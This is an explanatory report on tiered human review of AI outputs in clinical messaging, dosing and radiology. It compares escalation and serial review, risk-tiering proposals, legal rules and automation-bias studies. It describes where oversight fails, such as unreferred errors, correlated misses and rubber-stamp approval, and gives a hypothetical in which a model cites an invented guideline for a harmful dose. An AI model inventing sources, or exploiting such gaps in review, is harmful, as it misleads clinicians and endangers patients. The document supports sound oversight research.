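# Tiered human review of AI outputs: matching reviewers to what they can check

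## What tiered review is and what it assumes

Tiered human review divides the work of checking AI outputs among several reviewers. An organisation defines each level of review, or tier, by deciding who checks, what they check and which outputs reach them. Many organisations leave those choices open. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that calls for human oversight tend not to specify who does the reviewing, what evidence they have or whether they can overrule the system.

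For example, a primary care clinic might use a language model to draft a reply to each message that patients send through an online portal. A nurse compares the draft with the message and the patient's record, then sends it, corrects it or refers it to a physician. The physician sees only the drafts that the nurse refers.

Clinics divide their inboxes this way even without AI. At Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, nurses, medical assistants and administrators typically screen patients' messages first, then answer them or forward them to the primary care clinician, according to *Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language*. *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications* (2025) reports that UC San Diego Health began using AI drafts in spring 2023 and that hundreds of other institutions have since adopted the same tool.

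An early trial shows the attraction of tiered review. English, Laughlin and colleagues (2024), in *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages*, followed nine Colorado clinics from September 2023 to March 2024. GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, wrote the drafts. Nine of the 12 nurses in the survey agreed that they could deal with more messages without forwarding them.

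### Why one expert cannot check everything

The nurse and the physician check drafts to protect the patient. Developers can also use the reviewers' verdicts as labels to train the model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes AI checkers in both roles, as judges that score outputs during training and as monitors that watch outputs once the system is in use.

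Protecting users and training a model require different things from a reviewer. A nurse may see that a drafted dose is wrong without knowing the right one. A verdict that only rules out a particular answer is called a complementary label. A developer can train a model on it, but the patient still needs an answer, so someone more expert has to provide one. A missed error in a reply affects one patient, while a model can learn a mistake that reviewers make consistently in its training data. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that people can judge hard examples badly even with perfect information and extended time.

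Reviewers can miss wrong outputs, and they can raise false alarms by rejecting correct outputs or changing them for the worse. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer recognises as wrong. Both kinds of error matter, because a nurse who rejected every draft would have a detection rate of 100% but would also reject every correct draft. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers gather cues until they have enough evidence to step in.

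Even if experts do well on both counts, having them check everything may not be practical. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives two reasons why human supervision does not scale easily: a system may work faster than a person can review, or outside the reviewer's expertise. Either problem uses up verification capacity, which is the amount of checking a person or organisation can do well with the skill, time and access to evidence they have.

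Volume is already a burden in patient messaging. The Colorado clinics received 21,323 drafts in about half a year, and staff used 12% of them. At a large health system in New York City, the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). Checking a draft is also not always quicker than writing a reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots had to edit nearly every draft before sending it, and that measured time savings were inconsistent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a later analysis of 146,000 portal conversations that also suggests this.

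Software development has gone further, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reporting that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) considers large codebases in which reviewers were scarce even before AI agents began submitting changes.

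### Where the idea comes from

Hospitals vary how closely they supervise trainee doctors. The US requirements for residency programmes, which LSU GME's *VI.A. Patient Safety, Quality Improvement, Supervision, and Accountability* reproduces, base the level of supervision on each resident's training and ability and on the complexity and acuity of the patient's condition. The supervising physician has to be physically present for some activities, but may only need to review the care afterwards and give feedback for others.

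Auditors work in a similar way. The US audit regulator's supervision standard, the PCAOB's *AS 1201*, requires junior staff to bring significant issues to the engagement partner, who has primary responsibility for the audit. The partner must also review the documentation of significant judgements. How closely the partner supervises depends on the risk of a material misstatement and on each team member's knowledge, skill and ability. Others can help with the review, but this does not reduce the partner's responsibility. Sign-off therefore means approval by the person who takes responsibility for an output.

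AI researchers came to the problem through training AI systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used the term "scalable oversight" for cases in which people can judge a system's behaviour but cannot practically do so often. Its example was an office cleaning robot that should throw out stray sweet wrappers but put aside stray phones. The office workers could say whether they had lost anything, but the robot could not ask them about every object. One proposed experiment would give a learning system its reward in a random 10% of episodes and test whether it learned nearly as quickly as with a reward in every episode.

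Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, emphasize the difficulty of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of the behaviour as reasons for scalable oversight.

Bowman and colleagues also ran a type of experiment called sandwiching, which uses tasks that specialists can do but that neither unaided non-experts nor the model can. Non-experts supervise the model with some form of help, and researchers compare their results with the specialists'. People who chatted with an unreliable assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they had done unaided. The experiment used models from 2022, but the method is still in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable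 Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who commission software in everyday language and cannot judge the resulting code.

Sandwiching, like the clinic, involves a less expert reviewer and a more expert one, but the expert serves as a standard of comparison rather than a second check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still treats the reliability of nested oversight, in which weaker systems oversee stronger ones, as something for researchers to measure. Bodkin and colleagues know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. Evidence on how human tiers perform comes largely from medicine and auditing.

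### Serial review and escalation

In serial review, every output goes through every tier. In escalation, a tier passes selected outputs to a more expert tier, which sees only those. The clinic uses escalation. An audit combines the two, since staff raise issues as they find them and the partner reviews the important judgements whether or not staff have raised them. Some tiers can be machines. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) describes a system in which AI agents at several levels check medical outputs and call in a human clinician under preset conditions.

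The choice of structure greatly affects how many errors get through. Suppose the model drafts 10,000 replies and 500 are wrong. Under escalation, the nurse refers 300 (60%) of the wrong drafts to the physician, who recognises 270 (90%) of those as wrong. The other 230 reach patients, 200 because the nurse never referred them and 30 because the physician missed the error.

If both of them read everything, the nurse again catches 300 errors and misses 200. If the physician catches 90% of those 200, 20 remain. This assumes the two reviewers' misses are independent, so that the physician is as likely to catch an error the nurse missed as one the nurse found. If the physician catches only half of what the nurse missed, 100 remain.

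| Structure | What the physician catches | Errors caught | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 90% of the 300 referred errors | 270 | 230 |
| Serial, independent misses | 90% of the nurse's 200 misses | 480 | 20 |
| Serial, overlapping misses | 50% of the nurse's 200 misses | 400 | 100 |

More generally, let *a* be the share of errors the first tier flags and *b* the share of those flagged errors the second tier recognises. Escalation catches *ab* of all errors, here 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Let *c* be the second tier's detection rate on errors the first tier missed. Serial review leaves (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*) of all errors uncaught, which is 0.04 when *c* is 0.9 and 0.2 when *c* is 0.5.

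The value of *c* is easy to get wrong. To predict what serial review will catch, an organisation needs the second tier's detection rate on the errors that the first tier let through, which a test on a general mix of errors does not measure. If the physician catches 90% of all 500 errors, the physician misses 50, so at most 50 can get past both reviewers. For 100 to remain, the physician must catch no more than 80% of the whole batch, so an earlier test that gave 90% must have used easier errors.

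Under escalation, referral is the weak point. Even a perfect physician would leave 200 errors, because the nurse never referred them. If the nurse referred 80% of the errors and the physician still caught 90% of those, the pair would catch 360 and leave 140.

Escalation saves expert time. At one minute per draft, a physician needs about 167 hours to read all 10,000. If the nurse refers the 300 errors and, out of caution, a tenth of the 9,500 correct drafts, the physician reads only 1,250 drafts, which takes about 21 hours. Serial review catches 210 more errors than escalation if misses are independent, and each takes about 42 extra minutes of physician time. If the physician catches only half of the nurse's misses, serial review catches 130 more, at about 67 minutes each. The extra time may be worth spending on drug doses but not on appointment reminders.

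In the serial figures, an error counts as caught as soon as either reviewer objects. In practice the physician may disagree with the nurse's objection, which could let some errors back in. Some organisations use arbitration, in which another reviewer or a panel settles a disagreement between two earlier reviewers. Arbitration also takes time, which the hours above don't include.

### Four assumptions

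The case for tiers assumes that higher tiers detect more errors than lower ones. The calculation used detection rates of 90% for the physician and 60% for the nurse, but a job title guarantees neither. According to Gaube and colleagues, error detection depends on both how detectable the errors are and how well the overseer can identify them. An expert with a strong automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite other evidence that it is wrong, might do no better than a careful junior. *READY or Not* (2026) notes that mandatory oversight can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking. Testers can measure detection with planted errors, which are known mistakes put among the outputs to see whether reviewers find them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this for organisations that deploy AI agents.

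Escalation also assumes that a person or software can recognise the difficult outputs in advance. Routing, the rule that decides which reviewer, if any, sees an output, depends on this. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, not only on how competent the reviewers are. Amodei and colleagues noted in 2016 that a system meant to ask a human before doing anything dangerous must be good at judging which actions are dangerous. The nurse in the clinic has the same problem. In the survey by English and colleagues, eight of 12 nurses thought the drafts carried minimal risk of giving incorrect information, but only 12 of 43 physicians and advanced practice clinicians agreed. The survey doesn't show who was right, and the physicians may have received harder messages. Still, under escalation the nurses, who trusted the drafts more, would decide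 which ones the more sceptical clinicians see.

A machine's own confidence may be a poor substitute for the nurse's judgement. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, the AI agents often requested human review when their confidence was high. Most of the requests made with confidence above 0.90 involved cases that the system rated as high or critical risk. A rule that referred only low-confidence outputs would not have sent those cases to the clinician.

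The calculation also ignored time pressure. It held the physician's detection rate at 90% whether the physician read 1,250 drafts or 10,000, which favors serial review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that once the volume of material persistently exceeds reviewers' capacity, they keep approving it without really checking it.

Finally, tiers add protection only to the extent that they miss different errors. This matters most in serial review, where it accounts for the whole difference between 20 remaining errors and 100. Two reviewers who see the same fluent draft and the same incomplete record may overlook the same thing. Machine tiers can have this problem too. The AI configurations in *Beyond accuracy* came from a single model family, so their agreement was not independent evidence that they were right. Reviewers can also affect each other's effort. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring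 case with two designated overseers and found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between the two. Similarly, a nurse may read a draft less closely knowing that a physician will read it next, and the physician may do the same knowing that the nurse has approved it.

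## Choosing the basis for the tiers

The nurse in the clinic refers whatever seems too difficult, but an organisation can also set a rule in advance for assigning outputs to tiers. Most published proposals base that rule on the harm an error could do, on whether a clinician can realistically check the output and stop it, or on the reviewer's competence. One proposal instead leaves most of the sorting to AI agents. The proposals rest on different assumptions about reviewers, and the same output can be handled very differently under each.

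### Consequences of an error

*A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care medicine* (Devanand, Verghese and colleagues, 2026) sorts uses of language models in Australian intensive care by clinical risk, regardless of how advanced the model is. The risk depends on how much a wrong output could harm a patient, whether staff could reverse a decision based on it, and how much independent judgement a clinician needs to interpret the output and act on it safely.

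Tier 1 covers discharge summaries, handover notes and teaching material. A clinician reads the output before using it and remains responsible for it. Tier 2 outputs, such as guideline summaries and case summaries for ward rounds, may inform a clinician's reasoning but must not directly guide treatment. Clinicians should treat them like information from a junior colleague and check them against the patient's record or the original guideline. Tier 3 includes drug dosing, ventilator settings, triage and end-of-life decisions. The framework allows these uses only in supervised research or pilots, not in routine care with a more senior reviewer.

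Hospitals would write the tiers into their policies, though individual clinicians could use Tier 1 tools informally. The same text can belong to different tiers depending on how it is used. Material that helps a trainee revise for an exam belongs in Tier 1, but a resuscitation procedure that the trainee may follow at the bedside belongs in Tier 2 because a mistake in it could directly harm a patient.

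Tier 1 is based on the assumption that reviewers will easily notice and reverse errors, which may be optimistic for discharge summaries. The clinician who approves a summary has to spot any wrong medicines in a page of otherwise correct text, and if they miss them, the next doctor may prescribe from the summary. Devanand and five colleagues reached their tiers through discussion, and describe them as a basis for future evaluation rather than a guideline ready for use.

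*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) also ties scrutiny to the stakes, but for research done by AI agents. Software checks every result for consistency, format and basic statistical problems. People inspect a random sample along with anything the software flags, and they review high-stakes claims in full. Work also stops at checkpoints until a person has looked at it. A checkpoint can come when a project moves from exploration to testing a hypothesis, an agent's confidence falls below a threshold, the agent has used a set amount of computing, or results look abnormal.

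The proposal assumes that reviewers can recognise errors in what they inspect, but Mo cites evidence that this depends on what they receive. Luo and colleagues examined two AI systems that write research papers and found faults, such as leaked test data and selective reporting, that were easy to miss in the finished papers. Finding them required the logs and the code, so a full review of the paper alone could pass a bad result. Random sampling is better for estimating how often an agent is wrong than for stopping individual mistakes, because a 5% sample contains only about 5% of the errors.

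Mo would also give lighter oversight to agents that people have already checked extensively in a field, much as Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals reduces physician review in stages. This can conflict with sorting by consequence. If an agent with an excellent record makes a high-stakes claim, the claim would get a light check based on the agent's record but a full one based on the stakes. An organisation that adopts both rules has to decide which takes priority.

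### Whether a clinician can check and intervene

Neither scheme helps much if the reviewer approves everything. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (Xu, 2026) instead bases tiers on how far an AI system acts without meaningful human review. Its three-tiered liability escalation framework (T-LEF) is mainly for courts and regulators deciding who should pay when a patient is harmed.

In Tier 1, the AI summarises records or drafts routine messages, and the hospital carries the primary liability. Tier 2 systems suggest diagnoses or treatments. A clinician must approve each suggestion and document the approval, and shares liability with the developer. In Tier 3, the system triggers clinical orders directly, or human review is only nominal. An injured patient could then claim against the developer without proving negligence, and the developer could seek contributions from the hospital or others involved.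 The clinic's draft replies would probably fall in Tier 1, where Xu recommends human review but does not require it.

Xu considers oversight meaningful only if reviewers have enough time and information, are competent to judge the output and do not accept almost everything. Nobody can tell from a workflow diagram whether these conditions hold, so a system's tier also depends on how people use it. In one of Xu's hypothetical cases, a chatbot assesses suicide risk in a primary care clinic. Clinicians have to review an assessment only if its risk score exceeds a threshold, and over a year 99% of the "low-risk" assessments go unchanged. A patient whom the chatbot rated low-risk then dies by suicide. Xu places the system on the border of Tier 3 because it has a formal review step but works almost as if it had none.

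Xu provisionally suggests that acceptance above 95% should trigger a review of whether a Tier 2 system belongs in Tier 3. Xu cites a systematic review in which clinicians checked less as acceptance rates rose, which is a sound reason to have a trigger. But acceptance also depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A clinician who rejects only those 20 accepts 98% and triggers the review. If 100 are wrong and the clinician rejects 60 recommendations, acceptance is 94% and there is no review, even though the clinician accepted at least 40 wrong recommendations. The share of wrong recommendations that the clinician rejects would distinguish the two cases.

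Under T-LEF, it also matters whether a clinician could reasonably have found a particular error. Liability in Tier 2 may shift towards the developer if experts agree that the output was wrong and could cause harm, if it came with false support such as an invented citation, and if checking it required more than a competent clinician could reasonably do in normal working conditions. The last condition is the hardest to apply because it needs a standard for what clinicians can check at a given workload. Xu proposes experiments to set one.

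### What reviewers know and are allowed to do

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional society for health informatics, starts with the people who oversee a tool. Its proposed policy positions, *Comprehensive Application of Human Oversight for AI in Clinical Decision Support Tools*, call for people with expertise relevant to the decision and the power to affect it. They should take part at four points, which AMIA calls loops: designing the tool, using it with patients, approving it for deployment, and monitoring it afterwards. The bedside clinician is in only one of these loops. An informatics team might notice that a tool's accuracy has dropped over several months, which a clinician who sees one recommendation at a time could easily miss.

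AMIA also wants more human oversight as potential harm increases, but it generally treats tools as lower risk if a clinician stands between the output and the patient. This is partly circular, because adding a clinician lowers the risk rating, and a lower rating calls for less oversight. The reasoning holds only if the clinician can check the output, but AMIA warns that clinicians train in medicine rather than computing and may not understand how a tool works.

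Researchers at Duke Health and Erasmus MC, a Dutch university hospital, say an effective reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and the practical ability to intervene (Duke Health, *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*). Hospitals would have to provide for these conditions when they buy a system and for as long as they use it.

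The conditions overlap with Xu's, but Xu also looks at what reviewers do with their time and authority. A physician could have ten minutes for each recommendation and still approve all of them. Duke and Erasmus ask reviewers to know the AI system, while AMIA stresses expertise in the decision at hand. Someone who knows that a model sometimes invents guidelines has reason to check its citations, but recognising a wrong dose without looking it up takes knowledge of the drug.

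The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II argues that current oversight of medical AI relies too heavily on clinicians reviewing each recommendation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). If Price is right, testing a tool properly before a hospital adopts it may help more than adding a more senior clinician to an escalation path.

### Machine tiers with a person at the top

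*Tiered Agentic Oversight* assigns the lower tiers to AI agents that play roles such as nurse, physician and specialist. A routing agent decides which roles belong in each of up to three tiers. Each agent outputs a risk rating for the case, a confidence score between 0 and 1, its reasoning and a vote on whether to escalate. A single vote to escalate starts a referral, but the next tier can refuse it and return the case with comments.

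In the experiments, Tier 2 refused 15% of referrals from Tier 1, and Tier 3 refused about 30% of those from Tier 2. Errors can also be missed when a referral is refused. In the clinic example, escalation caught 270 of 500 errors. If the physician sent back 15% of the referred errors without a proper review, the pair would catch only about 230.

The agents often called in a human clinician when they were confident but considered the risk high. Their median confidence was higher in the cases they referred than in the cases they kept. This makes sense, because an agent can be sure that a case is dangerous. The scheme still depends on the agents' risk ratings, since a clinician may never see a dangerous case that the agents rate as low risk.

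Putting the strongest models in the lowest tier worked almost as well as using them in every tier, while using them only in the top tier made the system less safe. Removing the Tier 1 agents also did more damage than removing those in either higher tier. Both results fit the fact that the top tier cannot correct an error that never reaches it. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the results may not carry over to nurses and physicians, who get tired and have other work to do.

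In a study of the system, six doctors made their own decisions in 20 medical triage scenarios, then saw the agents' reasoning and rated it. The doctors averaged 51.8% on their own. The system got eight scenarios right by itself and 12 with the doctors' feedback, and the feedback never turned a right answer into a wrong one. The improvement is weak evidence because it comes from only four scenarios.

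The doctors' ratings are more informative about the referral rule. The reliability of their average ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.61 on whether a case needed human oversight, but only 0.26 on whether the system's final recommendation was appropriate. It was about −0.10, effectively no agreement, on whether the system had dealt with the main safety risks. Even experts may therefore be an uncertain standard for judging a triage decision. The doctors also rated how necessary the system's requests for human oversight were, but those ratings can't show how many dangerous cases it failed to refer.

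### What laws require of reviewers

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them (BMJ Future Health, 2026). Legal rules differ in what they require of the reviewer.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build AI systems classed as high-risk so that overseers can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, override their outputs and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A compliance guide for healthcare facilities, *The EU AI Act*, says that hospitals must designate qualified staff for each high-risk system and give them the technical means to adapt it or switch it off.

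For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist, the EU AI Act requires at least two people to verify a match before the organisation acts on it (IAPP, *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*). Article 14 requires them to do so separately and to have the necessary competence, training and authority, though it allows exceptions in policing and border control. Separate checks stop one reviewer from following the other, but both may still make the same mistake if they look at the same blurred image.

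None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometrics and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by those dates generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by then.

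The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that organisations using high-risk systems must still make sure that overseers are competent. The European Commission can also limit Article 14 for some regulated products if other EU law already gives equivalent protection. That power does not extend to Article 26, so the duty to choose competent overseers would remain.

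Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, a health insurer's AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the specific clinical issues, may decide what is medically necessary. The law therefore requires competence in the case at hand as well as a licence. It covers insurers' decisions about care rather than a physician's own use of AI.

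Under the FDA's test, some decision-support software can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying primarily on the software. The FDA revised its guidance on these tools in January 2026. Xu argues that language models fail the test because their explanations may not reflect how they produced the answer, their citations may be false or irrelevant, and a single confident recommendation hides uncertainty.

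The objection about explanations seems too strong. Mo distinguishes how someone arrives at a claim from how others justify it, and a physician can check a dose against the prescribing information without knowing how the model chose it. Xu's point about citations is harder to answer, since a physician who has to look up every source may save little time. Even a tool that passes the FDA's test may go to a physician too busy to review anything. Neither the EU nor the California rules set a detection rate that reviewers must reach.

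### One drug dose under three schemes

One of Xu's hypothetical cases shows how far the proposals can diverge. An 82-year-old patient with an irregular heartbeat weighs 58 kg and has a serum creatinine of 1.7 mg/dL, a sign of reduced kidney function. A language model recommends 5 mg of apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, twice a day, and cites guideline text that does not exist. The prescribing information calls for 2.5 mg twice a day for patients who meet at least two of three criteria, and this patient meets all three: an age of 80 or over, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. A busy physician approves the higher dose, and the patient has a severe bleed.

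If the patient in Xu's outpatient case had been in intensive care, the framework of Devanand and colleagues would have put drug dosing in Tier 3, where the model should recommend doses only as part of a research project or pilot. That restriction would have prevented this error, but it would also have blocked the model's correct recommendations.

T-LEF allows the recommendation, but the physician has to approve it, so it belongs in Tier 2 and needs a documented sign-off. It would move to Tier 3 if the software placed the order itself, or possibly if physicians approved nearly everything. Xu treats the invented guideline as grounds for shifting some of the liability to the developer. But this case may not pass Xu's own test of whether a clinician could have checked the output, because the prescribing information states the rule plainly and applying it takes three numbers from the patient's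 record. A court might reasonably expect a physician to look it up, even on a busy day.

Under *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, the result depends on whether the agents detect the error. An agent in the role of pharmacist might detect it and escalate the case, and a high risk rating would make a request for human review more likely. But if the agents treat the invented guideline as real, they may rate the risk as low and settle the case without human review. The paper acknowledges that agents built on the same model can make related errors.

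All three schemes could class a wrong dose as dangerous and still differ on whether a human check is enough protection. Devanand and colleagues don't rely on one, Xu relies on one if the physician can do it properly, and *Tiered Agentic Oversight* uses one when the agents request it. A rule based on competence might send the dose to a pharmacist, who may well know the criteria by heart. That would probably be the cheapest protection here, but an organisation would need to know that its pharmacists catch such errors more often than its physicians do.

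### Evidence for the proposals

Among the proposals compared here, only *Tiered Agentic Oversight* reports a test with human reviewers, and it does not compare different ways of dividing work among them. Researchers have tested clinicians as reviewers in other settings. For example, in a Google study, physicians oversaw an AI system called g-AMIE.

| Proposal | What determines the review | Support |
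|---|---|---|
| **Tested with human reviewers** | | |
| *Tiered Agentic Oversight* | AI agents' assessment of the case | Six doctors, 20 scenarios |
| **Only argued for** | | |
| Intensive-care framework (Devanand and colleagues) | Harm, reversibility and need for judgement | Literature review and agreement among six authors |
| Tiered verification for science (Mo) | Stakes, with checkpoints | Position paper |
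| T-LEF (Xu) | Autonomy from meaningful human review | Legal argument and hypothetical cases |
| Policy positions (AMIA) | Relevant expertise and potential harm | Proposed positions of a professional society |
| Duke–Erasmus conditions (Duke Health) | Knowledge, time, authority and ability to intervene | Commentary |

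## Finding out who can detect which errors

A hospital could use specialty and seniority, which are already in its staff records, to decide whether a pharmacist or a physician should check an apixaban dose. Several research teams have shown clinicians wrong AI advice to test how well these two factors predict who will detect the errors. Experience and specialist training often helped, though by very different amounts, and many specialists still followed the wrong advice.

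### Years of experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding is. The radiologists believed an AI system had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the categories. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

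| Experience | Radiologists | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a test without wrong outputs would not have shown the difference. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher.

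These figures may understate detection. A radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but chose another wrong category was counted as incorrect, despite having recognised the error. The study also had no unaided readings, so the fall from 82.3% to 45.5% combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

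The direction of the error matters too, as the inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than either other group to follow suggestions that were too high. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found a similar pattern when nine readers of brain scans saw false AI findings of aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these cases unremarkable without the AI and 23.3% with it. The figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced ones, though each percentage comes from only 30 ratings.

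An AI can also mislead readers by missing something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. Readers also spent less time looking at those cases. A test of reviewers should therefore treat invented findings and missed findings as separate error types.

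*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference by experience. In the experiment, 20 radiology residents read written reports of 15 fictional breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Ten residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their last two and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. When the estimate was wrong rather than right, the early residents' accuracy in recommending the next step fell from 77.3% to 45.3% overall, and from 92% to 48% for cancers. The advanced residents' overall accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%.

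The cases came from GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, but its age probably matters little because the researchers made the estimates wrong on purpose. The format may matter more, since residents saw a percentage and a short interpretation, whereas current models can generate long arguments for a wrong answer.

### Specialists and other physicians

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases with advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI.

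Among the radiologists, 28.3% correctly diagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice, and 27.5% got both wrong. Among the other physicians, 17.3% got both right and 41.7% got both wrong. Specialty helped, but overall the radiologists still diagnosed only about 50% of these cases correctly, compared with about 38% for the other physicians.

Two wrong cases per person are enough to compare large groups of radiologists, but not to tell which individuals are good at resisting errors. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on these results to choose who gets the difficult cases. Of the radiologists, 28.3% resisted both errors. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance on each case, about a quarter would get both right by luck and another quarter would get both wrong, which is close to the actual results. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who would follow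 wrong advice.

Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it was labelled as AI-generated, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses. Reviewers' stated scepticism may therefore be a poor predictor of how well they detect errors. Physicians in the Colorado survey trusted AI drafts less than nurses did, but this may not mean that they would catch more errors.

Studies give mixed evidence on whether specialty and seniority change how language models affect physicians' diagnoses. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the improvement. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) found no significant difference in how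 much a model helped intermediate and senior physicians, but with 42 participants it could easily have missed one. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a decision-support tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. Clinicians who had completed their training relied on the tool differently from trainees.

Another large experiment found that years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, had 140 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, using 324 cases and 15 possible findings. The radiologists gave each finding a probability from 0 to 100, and their error was its distance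 from the reference probability. With AI, some radiologists' average error fell by as much as 1.4 points, while others' rose by up to 1.3.

This is consistent with the mammography results, because Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of all the AI's predictions, most of which were fairly accurate. A junior radiologist might gain more than a senior one from good predictions and lose more from bad ones, and end up with the same net effect. When the AI was off by more than 80 points, the radiologists' own error rose by about 17 points on average.

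Radiologists who did better without AI also tended to do better with it, so skill at the task is worth measuring, even though it did not predict how much the AI would help. Yu and colleagues recommend testing how each radiologist responds to the AI on realistic cases before deciding whether to provide it.

### Training in the use of AI

An organisation might try to solve the problem by teaching reviewers about AI. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports the results. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. For half the physicians,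 three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8.3 to 19.7. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician. All participants had taken the 20-hour training course, so the trial shows that the training did not prevent automation bias, but it can't show whether the training reduced it.

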